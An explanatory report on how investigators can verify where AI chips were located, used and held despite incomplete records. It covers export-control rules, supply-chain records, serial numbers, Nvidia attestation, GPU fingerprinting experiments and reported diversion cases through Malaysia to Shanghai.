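# Verifying where AI chips were located, used and repaired from incomplete records

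## What has to be proved, and why the records run out

An AI chip, also called an accelerator or a data-centre GPU, is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or B300. Verifying a chip's past means establishing where it has been, what work it did and who held it, well enough to convince someone who does not trust the owner. If there is a complete custody chain, which records each party that held the chip and the date and place of each handover, the work is mostly checking that chain. Usually there isn't one. A chip can pass through a server maker, a distributor, several data centres and a repair shop in different countries. Each firm keeps the papers its own business needs, and nobody has the job of putting them together. An investigator has to work from whatever documents remain, the condition of the hardware, operating data and perhaps a signed reply from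 the chip.

The people who need such findings today are mostly those who enforce US export controls. Governments that sign an agreement on AI development may need them later.

### What the rules turn on

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls, decides on export licences and investigates breaches. Diversion means moving a chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow.

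Whether an export broke the rules can depend on who bought the chip as well as where it went. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever the company operates. Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement dates from November 2023. An unlicensed export to a Malaysian data centre can therefore break the rules if the buyer is headquartered in China.

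A chip in China may be there lawfully. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved licence applications for certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. House Foreign Affairs Committee data, as reported in HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, show approvals for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, though the number that arrived may be lower. The licences also carry conditions. Under the Federal Register text, the recipient is expected to screen its customers and keep out unauthorised remote users, so a licensed chip can be in the right building and still be used by someone who should not have access.

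What a chip is used for matters too, and in November 2026 BIS extended the controls to computing power that foreign data centres provide remotely. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators' measure of computing power, to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, by a TechCrunch conversion repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A chip can fall under the rule without moving. If a foreign data centre later starts serving such customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs authorisation then, according to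 National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The same rule introduced a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered buyers. For more than two years before the rule, companies in Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence, unless they had a parent in China or another listed country. Two identical servers in the same Singapore hall may differ in legal status because one arrived in 2025 and the other in December 2026. A finding about a chip's past must therefore include a date as well as a place and a name.

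A second possible use is arms control. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the American and Chinese governments could check each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement. They assume that a cheating state would have billions of dollars to spend on concealment. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into checking that declared uses of chips comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second check is much harder because it includes showing that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

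How many chips can go missing before it matters depends on the agreement. Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips running for months. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require states to declare every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. A shortfall of 500 H100s is below the scale that concerns Baker and colleagues, but it would be enough for 29 undeclared clusters above the treaty's threshold.

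### Three questions and four strengths of claim

Where a chip was, what it did and who held it are separate questions. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sorts current checks in much the same way, into end-location, end-use and end-user verification. For rented chips, answering one question may not answer the others. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access could make up a quarter of China's total AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). A flawless location history for one of those chips might place it in Singapore throughout, but would not show whose models ran on it. The question of who held it can also have several correct answers, such as the company that bought the chip, the landlord of the data centre, a lender with a claim on the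 chip and the customer who rents time on it.

Claims also differ in strength. A claim about location might be that a chip was present at one moment, that it was present throughout a period, that it was never in a given place, or that no chips exist beyond those on the list. People easily confuse these claims.

Suppose an operator near Kuala Lumpur declares 800 chips. Inspectors visit on 3 March, find 800 and confirm the identity of every one. They return on 3 September and find the same 800. This establishes that the chips were there on those two days, but they could have been shipped out, used elsewhere and returned in the six months between. They could also have been in China before March. If the supplier's books show 1,000 chips sold to this operator, 200 remain unexplained. Those 200 are the unaccounted-for balance, which is the number of chips known to have been supplied minus those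 found and those credibly explained as scrapped, lost or transferred. The operator's declaration was correct about the 800 chips it listed but incomplete because it left out the other 200.

Stronger claims need different evidence, not just more of the same inspection. To show that a chip was present throughout a period, the verifier has to make the gaps between sightings too short for a round trip. A chip seen in Kuala Lumpur at noon and again at one o'clock could not have been in Shenzhen in between. Scher and Thiergart's general approach is to locate chips at some starting point and watch them from then on, with cameras or with mechanisms on the chip. This doesn't cover the time before the watch began, so proving that a chip was never in China requires coverage back to the factory. A single confirmed sighting in China is enough to refute the claim.

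Proving that a list of chips is complete requires a count from the supply side or a search for undeclared sites, because inspecting the listed chips cannot show whether others are missing. Completeness is easier to establish for new chips than for old ones. Fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, so a count could start there. But millions of chips were already in circulation when they wrote, and they knew of no central tracking of them.

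### From die to scrap

*A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* (Jacobs) describes a supply chain in which chips are designed in the United States, fabricated at TSMC in Taiwan, sent to equipment makers for final assembly, and then sold through a network of resellers. The table follows one chip along that route and beyond it, and shows the usual case because practice varies between firms.

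| Stage | Who normally keeps a record | Where the trail usually stops |
|---|---|---|
| Die, the bare piece of silicon | Foundry and chipmaker: production batch, test results | Inside those firms, which treat the data as confidential |
| Module, the die packaged with memory and mounted on a board | Chipmaker: serial number, first buyer | At the first sale |
| Server and rack | Server maker: which modules went into which machine, warranty | When someone resells the machine or swaps a part |
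| Distribution and export | Distributor, reseller, carrier, customs: invoices, waybills, export filings | At the recipient named on the papers |
| Data centre | Operator: equipment list, operating logs. Landlord: lease, power supply, site access. Lender and insurer: list of the equipment they finance or cover | When the lease, loan or policy ends; many lists go down to the server and no further |
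| Repair | Manufacturer or repair shop: fault, parts exchanged | When an independent shop does the work |
| Resale | Seller and broker: invoice | At the first private sale after which nobody reports the new owner |
| Scrap | Recycler: certificate of disposal | At the batch, if the certificate does not list individual chips |

Export is the best-documented stage. An export can generate a licence, a purchase order, a commercial invoice, an end-user statement, an electronic filing with the US government, a waybill and a warehouse receipt. Avellar and Grunewald propose checking these against one another for a random sample of chips, but they explain that this works only part of the way down the supply chain. The few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, sell mostly to many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what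 happens after a distributor or reseller sells a chip on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert it. They must ask if they see warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. The foreign reseller is liable under US law, but inspecting its records may require a foreign government's cooperation. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that document checks are practical mainly for confirming that US companies and their subsidiaries do not themselves sell to prohibited customers.

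Diversion tends to start after chips have been legally exported. Grunewald says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor re-exporting chips from a third country that received them legally. The original export papers can therefore be in order even if the chips are later smuggled.

Records from inside the data centre are missing for a different reason, because often nobody has to keep the ones an investigator would want. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, which give cumulative shipments, but Avellar and Grunewald note that its general record-keeping rules do not cover logs of what is on site. One group of operators, the Data Center Validated End Users, had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but the November 2026 rule abolished that authorisation. The rule also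 introduced monthly reports on chips that go to US-headquartered buyers in the five newly controlled countries. The National Law Review's list of what these reports must contain includes the parties, destination, product, quantity and date, but not serial numbers. The reports will therefore help BIS count deliveries, but will do much less to help it recognise a particular chip two years later.

Lenders and insurers may know more, since they have money at stake in the equipment. An Nvidia spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* called servers "financeable assets" that help start-ups raise capital. A bank that lends against servers has reason to want a list of them, but only until the loan ends.

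Repair records are sparsest where they would be most useful. Maruccia (2025) reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo told reporters the company does not support or repair restricted products. If Nvidia holds to that, a diverted chip that breaks will go to an independent shop or stay broken, and Nvidia will have no repair record for it, just as it has none for a chip that never failed. Rizzo also said that Nvidia's export controls extend to sales of older chips on secondary markets. If he meant that Nvidia follows each chip from owner to owner, his claim is hard to reconcile with the reseller network that Avellar and Grunewald describe.

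At the end of its life, a chip can be removed from the records just because someone says it was scrapped. The draft treaty therefore counts broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as functional until the treaty body has arranged certification of their destruction. The rule is strict, but without something like it, an owner could claim that any missing chips had been scrapped.

### How a record fails

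It matters why a record is no help. It may be missing because the operator never kept a log or because the shell company that held the invoices has dissolved. It may also be false. In October 2026 US prosecutors announced the arrest of Greg Lui, a Californian company owner, in a case where he and others allegedly sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. According to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, prosecutors say the paperwork listed permitted end users and destinations that needed no licence. No court has yet tested the charges.

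A record may also exist but be withheld, sometimes for an innocent reason. The US government, for example, keeps export filings confidential to protect commercial and security interests, so an outside auditor cannot consult them without a special arrangement. But if a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, that refusal has counted since November 2026 as a warning sign that the exporter has to resolve before shipping.

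The most misleading records are accurate but describe the wrong object, because every check of the document itself will succeed. A shipping total can correctly count deliveries without showing what is in the building today. A server's serial number still identifies the chassis after a technician has replaced the modules inside. In the 2026 case against three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, prosecutors allege that non-working replicas with serial-number labels stood in for servers that had already gone to China. More paperwork about those labels would not have helped, because someone had to match the records to the hardware.

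### What a piece of evidence is worth

Most evidence about a chip's past is suggestive at best, and it helps to have a measure of how suggestive. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. It tells an investigator how far to shift the odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose investigators suspect an operator of diverting a shipment and ask for the warehouse log of its arrival, but there is none. In this invented example, 60% of operators who divert chips cannot produce such a log, and neither can 20% of honest operators. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. If one in twenty shipments of this kind is diverted, the odds of diversion were 1 to 19 before the request and are now 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%. The missing log justifies a closer look, but the operator is still probably honest.

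If instead no rule requires the log and half of honest operators never keep one, the ratio falls to 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. A missing log then raises the probability of diversion only from 5% to about 6%, which makes it almost worthless as evidence. This is one argument for compulsory inventories, apart from the information they record, because once every honest operator keeps a log, a missing one is evidence of diversion.

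A likelihood ratio applies only to a particular claim. If a chip in the Kuala Lumpur example had sent the inspectors a properly signed reply on 3 March, that would be very strong evidence that this chip was there that day. But the reply's likelihood ratio would be close to 1 for the claim that the operator has another 200 chips somewhere else.

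## Establishing which chip it is: serial numbers, keys and fingerprints

A record is useful only if someone can match it to a particular piece of hardware. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* reports that one company disclosed 32 servers with Nvidia H200 chips at a Shanghai data centre, but its documents gave no serial numbers. Without them, an investigator can't look the servers up in a sales ledger. Another company's papers from the same data centre did include a serial number, for a GB300 NVL72 (a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips). Bloomberg entered it in a public warranty database and found the maker, Gigabyte of Taiwan, and the model, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Gigabyte would not say who had bought the rack or when.

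Even with Gigabyte's help, the number would have identified only a rack. Checking whether the rack still holds the 72 chips it left the factory with requires identifiers that belong to the chips themselves.

### From the rack label to the chip

A common type of H100 server holds eight GPU modules on one baseboard inside a chassis. Each part can have its own serial number, and technicians can separate the parts. A rack or chassis serial number identifies only the rack or chassis itself.

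Software can also report a GPU's position. The documentation for nvidia-smi, Nvidia's command-line tool for managing GPUs, lists a chassis serial number, a slot number, a tray index and a module number. In the server that Lenovo's *Remove an H100 GPU* covers, a GPU in socket 1 appears as slot 21 and module 1. If a technician moves it to socket 5, it appears as slot 17 and module 5. The GPU's address on the server's internal PCI bus can also change when someone adds, removes or moves a card. Position numbers are still worth keeping, because two logs that place the same GPU in different chassis show that somebody moved it. But establishing that it is the same GPU requires a number that moves with it.

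The baseboard also has its own identity. *Locating GPU Serial Number* (2023), an Nvidia guide, explains how to read the serial number of every installed GPU through a server's remote management interface, which lists the baseboard as a separate assembly. To replace a baseboard, a technician following Lenovo's *Remove the H100 GPU baseboard* unscrews the GPUs from it and then installs a new baseboard. If the same eight GPUs go back in, an inventory based on baseboard serials will wrongly show all eight as gone. An inventory based on chassis serials, however, will not show when a single GPU has been replaced.

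The GPU's board serial number is more useful. Nvidia describes it as globally unique and unchangeable, and it matches the number printed on the board, so an inspector can read it with the power off. But it identifies the board, and on some products several GPUs share a board and therefore a serial number, so Nvidia recommends that administrators select GPUs by UUID or PCI address. A PCI address doesn't help an investigator, for the reason above. The UUID is useful because it is unique to the GPU and can't be changed, though it doesn't appear on any physical label. Nvidia also gives each GPU a 64-bit Per Device Identifier (PDI), which is embedded in the chip.

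| Identifier | What it belongs to | After a baseboard replacement | After the GPU moves to another server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack or chassis serial | Cabinet or case | Unchanged | Stays with the old server |
| Slot, tray and module number | Position in the server | Unchanged if the GPU returns to the same socket | Can change |
| Baseboard serial | Board that carries the GPU modules | Changes | Stays with the old server |
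| GPU board serial | The GPU's own board | Unchanged | Moves with the GPU |
| UUID and PDI | The GPU; the PDI is in the chip itself | Unchanged | Moves with the GPU |
| Identity key | Fuses in the chip | Unchanged | Moves with the GPU |

Different parties often record different kinds of number for the same machine. An invoice might list chassis serials, a warehouse photograph might show board labels, and a monitoring log might contain only UUIDs. All three could be accurate, but investigators couldn't match them without a record that pairs one kind of number with another. Such a record is easy to create while the server is running, because one nvidia-smi query returns the board serial, the UUID and the PDI together. Once someone has broken up the server and sold the parts, the pairing may survive only in the manufacturer's files, or not at all.

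### How a chip proves its identity

A UUID in a log shows that some software reported that number. It does not prove that the GPU was there, since anyone who has seen the number can write it down. Attestation is stronger evidence because it relies on a secret that the chip can use without disclosing it.

Nvidia's white paper on the H100 says the company burns a different private key into the fuses of each chip during manufacture, keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private one. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, which anyone with the public key can check. Blackwell chips also have a private key in fuses and never expose it to software, firmware or the host computer, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Replacing the baseboard or server does not change the key.

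An attestation goes as follows:

1. The verifier generates a random number of at least 128 bits, called a nonce, and sends it to the GPU as a challenge.
2. The GPU puts the nonce into a report, along with measurements of its firmware and configuration.
3. The GPU signs the report with an attestation key, which it generates again at every full reset. The permanent identity key signs a certificate that vouches for the attestation key.
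4. The verifier checks that the report contains the right nonce and that the signature is valid.
5. The verifier follows the certificates from the attestation key to the identity key and on up to Nvidia's own root certificate, checking that none has expired and that Nvidia has revoked none of them.
6. The verifier compares the firmware measurements with Nvidia's reference values.

Because the verifier has only just chosen the nonce, the GPU must have signed the report after the challenge went out. Nvidia's remote attestation service also stores each nonce for 24 hours and is designed to reject a second request that uses the same nonce for the same device.

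Passing attestation shows only that some genuine Nvidia GPU with approved firmware replied, so an investigator tracing custody also needs to save the device identifier. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the results include this identifier alongside the checks on the nonce, signature and certificates. The process for a single GPU is the same on Hopper, the H100's generation, and on Blackwell, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. An outside verifier has to trust Nvidia but doesn't need the owner to supply the certificates, because they are available from a public web service that Nvidia runs.

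Attestation also has practical limits. Nvidia built it for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data and code on a machine that someone else operates. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the feature needs an Intel or AMD processor with matching security functions. An operator who has never used it may have to reconfigure servers before an investigator can challenge the GPUs. A GPU that is broken or in a crate cannot respond to a challenge.

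Old attestations can fill gaps in a record. If a cloud customer challenged a GPU in 2025 and kept the signed report, the nonce and the time, they have evidence that this particular chip was running then. The evidence is much weaker if the chip's owner chose the nonce and kept the only copy, because there is then only the owner's word for the date. A standard attestation report also doesn't establish where the chip was.

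People can falsify labels, and someone with physical access to a chip can put its keys at risk. The Information reported in December 2024, according to The Edge Malaysia, that some customers had falsified the serial numbers of servers containing Nvidia chips. Five people involved in smuggling said they had so far escaped detection in recent inspections by Super Micro. These anonymous sources had an interest in the trade, but their accounts are a good reason not to accept a matching label as proof. On keys, Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats that Nvidia's confidential computing does not cover. That exclusion may be reasonable for a company renting GPUs from a large cloud provider, but it matters more in a diversion case, where the suspect has the chip.

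### Fingerprints from manufacturing variation

A fingerprint is a measurable trait that differs from one chip to the next because of manufacturing variation. It needs no stored secret. According to *CPU-Auth* (2026), a usable fingerprint must vary enough to single out a device among those it might be confused with, and must remain stable over time and under changing conditions. The paper describes fingerprints as inherently less secure than dedicated key-storage hardware, but cheaper and easier to use at scale.

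Some traits identify only a chip's model. Different GPU architectures round numbers slightly differently, and the small errors that build up in a long calculation form a recognisable pattern. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses this pattern to check which model of GPU ran a computation. Because all GPUs of one model produce the same pattern, the method could expose an operator who presents a different model as an H100, but it can't distinguish one H100 from another.

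Research on telling identical GPUs apart began with web tracking. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) used a web page to measure speed differences between the execution units inside a GPU. The page asks the GPU to draw several points at once and gives one of them a much slower calculation, so the total time depends mainly on the unit handling that point. Repeating this with a different slow point each time produces a series of timings that serves as the fingerprint. The study collected almost 371,000 fingerprints from over 2,500 volunteers' devices, which were ordinary consumer machines. Adding the GPU timings to an existing tracking method increased the median time it could follow a device by up to 67%, though this figure doesn't measure how often devices were correctly identified. The work established that nominally identical GPUs differ in ways that software can measure,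 even from inside a browser.

Evidence from data-centre hardware is newer and more limited. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compares two L40s, a data-centre GPU, by how long each processing unit takes to fetch data from its GPU's shared cache. The average times were almost the same, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the patterns across units differed, with a correlation of only 0.63. After correction for the averages, the unit-by-unit differences had a standard deviation of 12.4 cycles, compared with measurement noise of 0.006 cycles.

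However, two chips are a very small sample. Each L40 has 142 working units out of a possible 144, and the paper suggests that the choice of disabled units contributes to the pattern, so it may explain part of the difference between the two chips. There are only 10,296 ways to choose two units from 144. If the pattern depended mostly on that choice, many chips in a large population would look alike.

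Stability has been tested even less. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports that similar maps on two Blackwell GPUs barely changed under heavy load, with correlations of at least 0.9998 between measurements within a run. This is encouraging, but a custody investigation needs the maps to stay stable for years, including through shipping and repair. The two GPUs were also different products, and the paper acknowledges that telling them apart does not prove the method can distinguish two GPUs of the same model.

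### Tee and Happel's test on 24 H200s

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the needs of chip verification. It一tests an alternative to keys for identifying the chip that answers a location check. Many threads, the small streams of instructions that a GPU runs in parallel, race to read a shared counter and raise it by one. The value each thread reads shows its place in the order of arrival, which varies from one GPU to another because of small hardware differences. Hohentanner and colleagues had already used such races to fingerprint GPUs. Tee and Happel made the signal clearer by warming up the GPU, letting only one thread in each processing unit compete at a time, and repeating the race many times.

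The fingerprint also depends on a seed, a number that the verifier sends as a challenge. The seed determines which thread competes in each unit and how long it waits before starting. The same chip therefore produces a different fingerprint for each seed, and a new seed requires a new measurement. In a separate check with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, the fingerprints for different seeds were clearly distinct.

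This design requires each chip to be enrolled before it is sold, which means running the function on it with a set of random seeds and storing the resulting fingerprints. After the sale, a trusted server sends the chip one of those seeds and compares the reply with the stored fingerprint. Each check uses up a seed, so the number of enrolled seeds limits the number of checks.

For the main test, Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s through the cloud marketplace vast.ai. They ran the function 10 times on each GPU with each of 2 seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they treated 8 runs as the enrolment record and the other 2 as later checks, and combined the results across the possible splits. To identify a GPU, they compared its new fingerprint with every stored fingerprint for the same seed and chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute differences.

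| Check | Correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Two runs, using the better match | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

Guessing would have been right about 4% of the time, so the signal is real. If the errors fell evenly across the other 23 GPUs, the likelihood ratio was about 1,900, meaning a single run on the right GPU was about 1,900 times more likely to match a given record than a run on any particular wrong one.

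That ratio applies to a choice among 24. In a registry of a million chips, the correct record would have to match more closely than 999,999 others. Tee and Happel expect that larger populations would need more fingerprints, both at enrolment and at each check. Even a small error rate could cause problems in practice. The interval for paired runs includes an error rate of 1.5%, which would mean 12 wrong identifications among the 800 chips in the Kuala Lumpur example.

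The test also didn't include any GPUs from outside the enrolment set, a case that matters for enforcement. An unfamiliar chip would still have a closest match, so to reject it, a verifier needs a limit on how far a fingerprint may differ from the stored one. Tee and Happel found that fingerprints from the same GPU were generally much closer together than those from different GPUs, which suggests that such a limit is possible. But occasional runs on the same GPU differed a lot, so a strict limit would sometimes reject the right chip.

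Tee and Happel say nobody has yet shown that the fingerprints survive transport, power cycling, temperature changes and years of use, during which the transistors age. For fingerprints that drift, they suggest modelling the change or enrolling each chip under several conditions. They also have not shown that producing the right fingerprint in time requires live access to the chip. They think settling this would take repeated adversarial testing, preferably with the manufacturer's knowledge of the hardware, and they propose developing many different fingerprinting functions so that security does not depend on one. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, which is long enough for small variations in computing time to blur an estimate of the chip's distance.

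The time needed for enrolment looks manageable. With 8 runs per seed, enrolling enough seeds for one check a month over five years would take about 23 minutes per chip. Timing is harder, because enrolment has to happen before anyone needs the result.

### Why the date of enrolment matters

A fingerprint can establish a chip's continuity only from the date it was first recorded. Suppose an operator bought an H200 in 2024 and inspectors first fingerprint it in March 2027. A match that September would be good evidence that it is the same chip they fingerprinted in March, but it would not show where the chip was between 2024 and March 2027. Establishing continuity over that earlier period would require a fingerprint recorded before the chip was sold.

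Enrolling the chip at the factory would extend the comparison back to the start of its life. A match in 2027 would then link the chip to a production record and, if the manufacturer's files are good enough, to its first buyer. Like the two inspections near Kuala Lumpur, the match still would not show what happened to the chip in between.

Nvidia has kept the public keys of its H100 and Blackwell chips, which is equivalent to enrolling them at the factory. When a chip's earlier paperwork is missing, a signed reply from the chip is therefore more useful than a new fingerprint, as long as the key has not been compromised. The reply shows that this is the chip Nvidia gave that key to. To identify the first buyer, Nvidia would also have to link the key to a board serial number and the serial number to a sale. Fingerprints could provide further evidence if the key were in doubt, but chips already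 in circulation were not fingerprinted before they were sold.

Late enrolment is still worth doing. Suppose the H200 from 2024 turns up in 2028 in a seized server in another country, with no readable label and no working attestation. If its fingerprint matches the one from March 2027, investigators know which operator had it then and can ask when and how it left. Without the enrolment, they would have an H200 they could not identify. The enrolment record should contain the board serial, UUID, PDI, device certificate and fingerprint together, so that an investigator who later recovers only one of them can find the rest. It should also give the date, the place and the name of whoever took the measurements.

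## Shipping, installation and loan records

When nobody recorded a chip's identifiers at the factory, investigators must rely on paperwork made for other purposes, such as a customs entry to clear a shipment, a lease for data centre space or a filing that protects a bank's claim on a machine. These records are valuable partly because the people who wrote them rarely had export controls in mind. A bank employee, for example, copies a serial number into a loan file so that the bank can seize the right machine if the borrower stops paying.

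The basic step is to find a detail that appears in records kept by two parties. A serial number works best. Without one, investigators have to match company names, dates, quantities and prices, which several shipments may share. They can work forwards from a sale or backwards from where the equipment turned up. In the Shanghai case of November 2026, investigators traced the equipment back as far as the first buyer.

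### The Shanghai rack, link by link

Shanghai Innovation Bank lent 96 million yuan, about $14 million, to Shanghai Shuoyao, which offered a GB300 NVL72 rack as collateral. The rack was at the Yangtze River Delta Project data centre, and documents filed with Chinese regulators in November gave its serial number, according to Bloomberg's investigation in The Straits Times. The documents are good evidence that the bank accepted this rack as collateral. They don't show that anyone from the bank inspected it, and borrowers sometimes overstate what they own.

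The warranty database matched the serial number to a Gigabyte GB300 NVL72, the product described in the loan papers. This makes the filing more credible, because an invented number would be unlikely to belong to exactly that product. But the match does not show where the rack is, since someone could have copied the number from a rack in another country.

Three days after Bloomberg's report, Gigabyte spokesman Vincent Liu said at a press conference that the company had traced the serial numbers to shipments made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 (The Straits Times, *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*). *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (The Rakyat Post, 2026) reports that Gigabyte described the rack as a sample unit and said it had obtained the required export permits and a signed agreement against resale to restricted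 destinations.

This establishes, on Gigabyte's word, who received the rack first and roughly when. Gigabyte is independent of Shuoyao but has its own interest in showing that the original sale was lawful. It has not named the customer, so outsiders can't check its account with the buyer. The claim that the rack is now in Shanghai still depends on the loan papers, because a sales ledger in Taiwan doesn't show where the rack is now.

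If both records are right, the rack reached Shanghai within about a year, between the delivery in late 2025 and the filing in November 2026. What happened in between is unknown:

- whether the Malaysian customer sold the rack, lent it or lost it
- who carried it, and through which countries
- who imported it into China, and on what date
- whether its original chips are still in it.

Gigabyte says it doesn't know how the rack got to Shanghai and has asked the customer to explain. The obvious documents to request next would be the customer's delivery receipt and any resale invoice, followed by the waybill and the Chinese import entry. A GB300 rack can weigh more than 1,500 kg, so if this one was shipped whole, its weight might help investigators find it in freight records. It is uncertain how much Malaysia can do because, according to The Rakyat Post, its government acknowledges that it has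 no specific law to stop companies re-exporting chips.

After setting up a new rack, the installer normally runs an acceptance test, and the buyer signs the result before paying. If the test log lists the GPUs by serial number or UUID, it shows which chips were working in that rack on that day. An insurance schedule is less detailed, but it can give the address and value of the equipment and the dates of cover. The schedule is better evidence if the insurer inspected the site than if it just copied the owner's list.

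### Records without serial numbers

The evidence is much weaker for other equipment at the same data centre. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server there, which also uses Blackwell chips, when it obtained a 90 million yuan loan in late 2025 from a leasing firm owned by a local government agency. Bloomberg reported the description but no serial number trace, so the evidence is Kezhan's own statement to its lender. Kezhan is also the company that disclosed 32 H200 servers without serial numbers.

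A customs record shows how some of this hardware may have arrived. In May 2025 Kezhan was the named recipient of an $11 million shipment flown from Malaysia to Shanghai. The record listed the goods as "storage chassis" but gave the product code for computing servers. The unit price was $264,108, which Bloomberg considered too high for a storage chassis but within the range for servers with Nvidia's Hopper chips. Comparing the fields of a customs entry can expose a false or careless description.

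These could be the 32 H200 servers, since the recipient and the price fit, but $11 million at that unit price buys about 42 units. Some of the servers might have gone elsewhere, or the two records might concern different equipment. Comparing serial numbers would settle this in minutes.

Reuters found more equipment in a Chinese central-bank registry of assets pledged for loans and leases. The Straits Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China* reports up to 764 servers and modules, valued at $270 million. The total consists of 512 servers in five leasing deals, mostly listed at the Shanghai site, and 252 "modules" that another company pledged in April 2026 without giving their location. The $270 million is the value of the assets covered by the financing, which may not represent separate purchases. The records also don't show that the chips were restricted,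 or when and how they entered China.

Technical details can help narrow down which chip a record refers to. One deal covered 128 servers with eight graphics processors each and listed their computing power as "989 PFLOPs". If that is the total, each chip has about 966 teraflops, close to the 989 that Nvidia publishes for an H100 in a common number format. However, the H800, which Nvidia made for China and could sell there until export controls tightened in late 2023, has the same rating. The figure therefore suggests the chip's generation but does not establish whether its export was legal.

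The registry also lists more than 10,000 of Nvidia's ConnectX-7 network cards at the Shanghai site. In a common server design each GPU has its own card, so these would be enough for about 10,000 GPUs. The 512 eight-GPU servers would hold only 4,096. The difference might come from servers that nobody pledged as collateral, or from spare cards and other uses. Lenders record only what secures their loans, so a collateral registry can reveal undeclared equipment but cannot show that a list of equipment is complete.

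### Tenders, trade data and the C4ADS investigation

Public tenders and investment approvals come before anyone has the chips. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) reports that Bloomberg reviewed such documents for data centres in western China in 2025 and found plans for about 115,000 H100 and H200 chips. US officials estimated at the time that only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, and people familiar with the black market doubted that any network could smuggle over 100,000. Nvidia replied that posting enquiries for restricted GPUs is not the same as building a working data centre. That is fair but incomplete. A tender proves that someone wanted the chips and a signed contract proves that someone agreed to supply them, but only a delivery or acceptance record proves that they arrived.

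C4ADS, an American non-profit funded mostly by the US government, combined procurement documents with trade records in an investigation published in September 2026. It searched both for restricted chips, then examined the companies on either side of each transaction.

C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that it says were diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments contained A100s, H100s and AD102-series chips. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* gives 2022 to 2025 for the transactions that C4ADS analysed.

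C4ADS searched Chinese procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million). The chips were often part of large orders covering many products and vendors, so C4ADS had to read the contracts item by item to find them. It had done similar work before, reviewing more than 100,000 procurement documents for an investigation with the *New York Times*.

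At about $30,000 per chip, the price implied by the university contracts, $13.4 million would buy about 450 chips, less than 2% of the officials' 2025 estimate. The totals are small partly because C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the records, so it would have missed an entry like Kezhan's "storage chassis".

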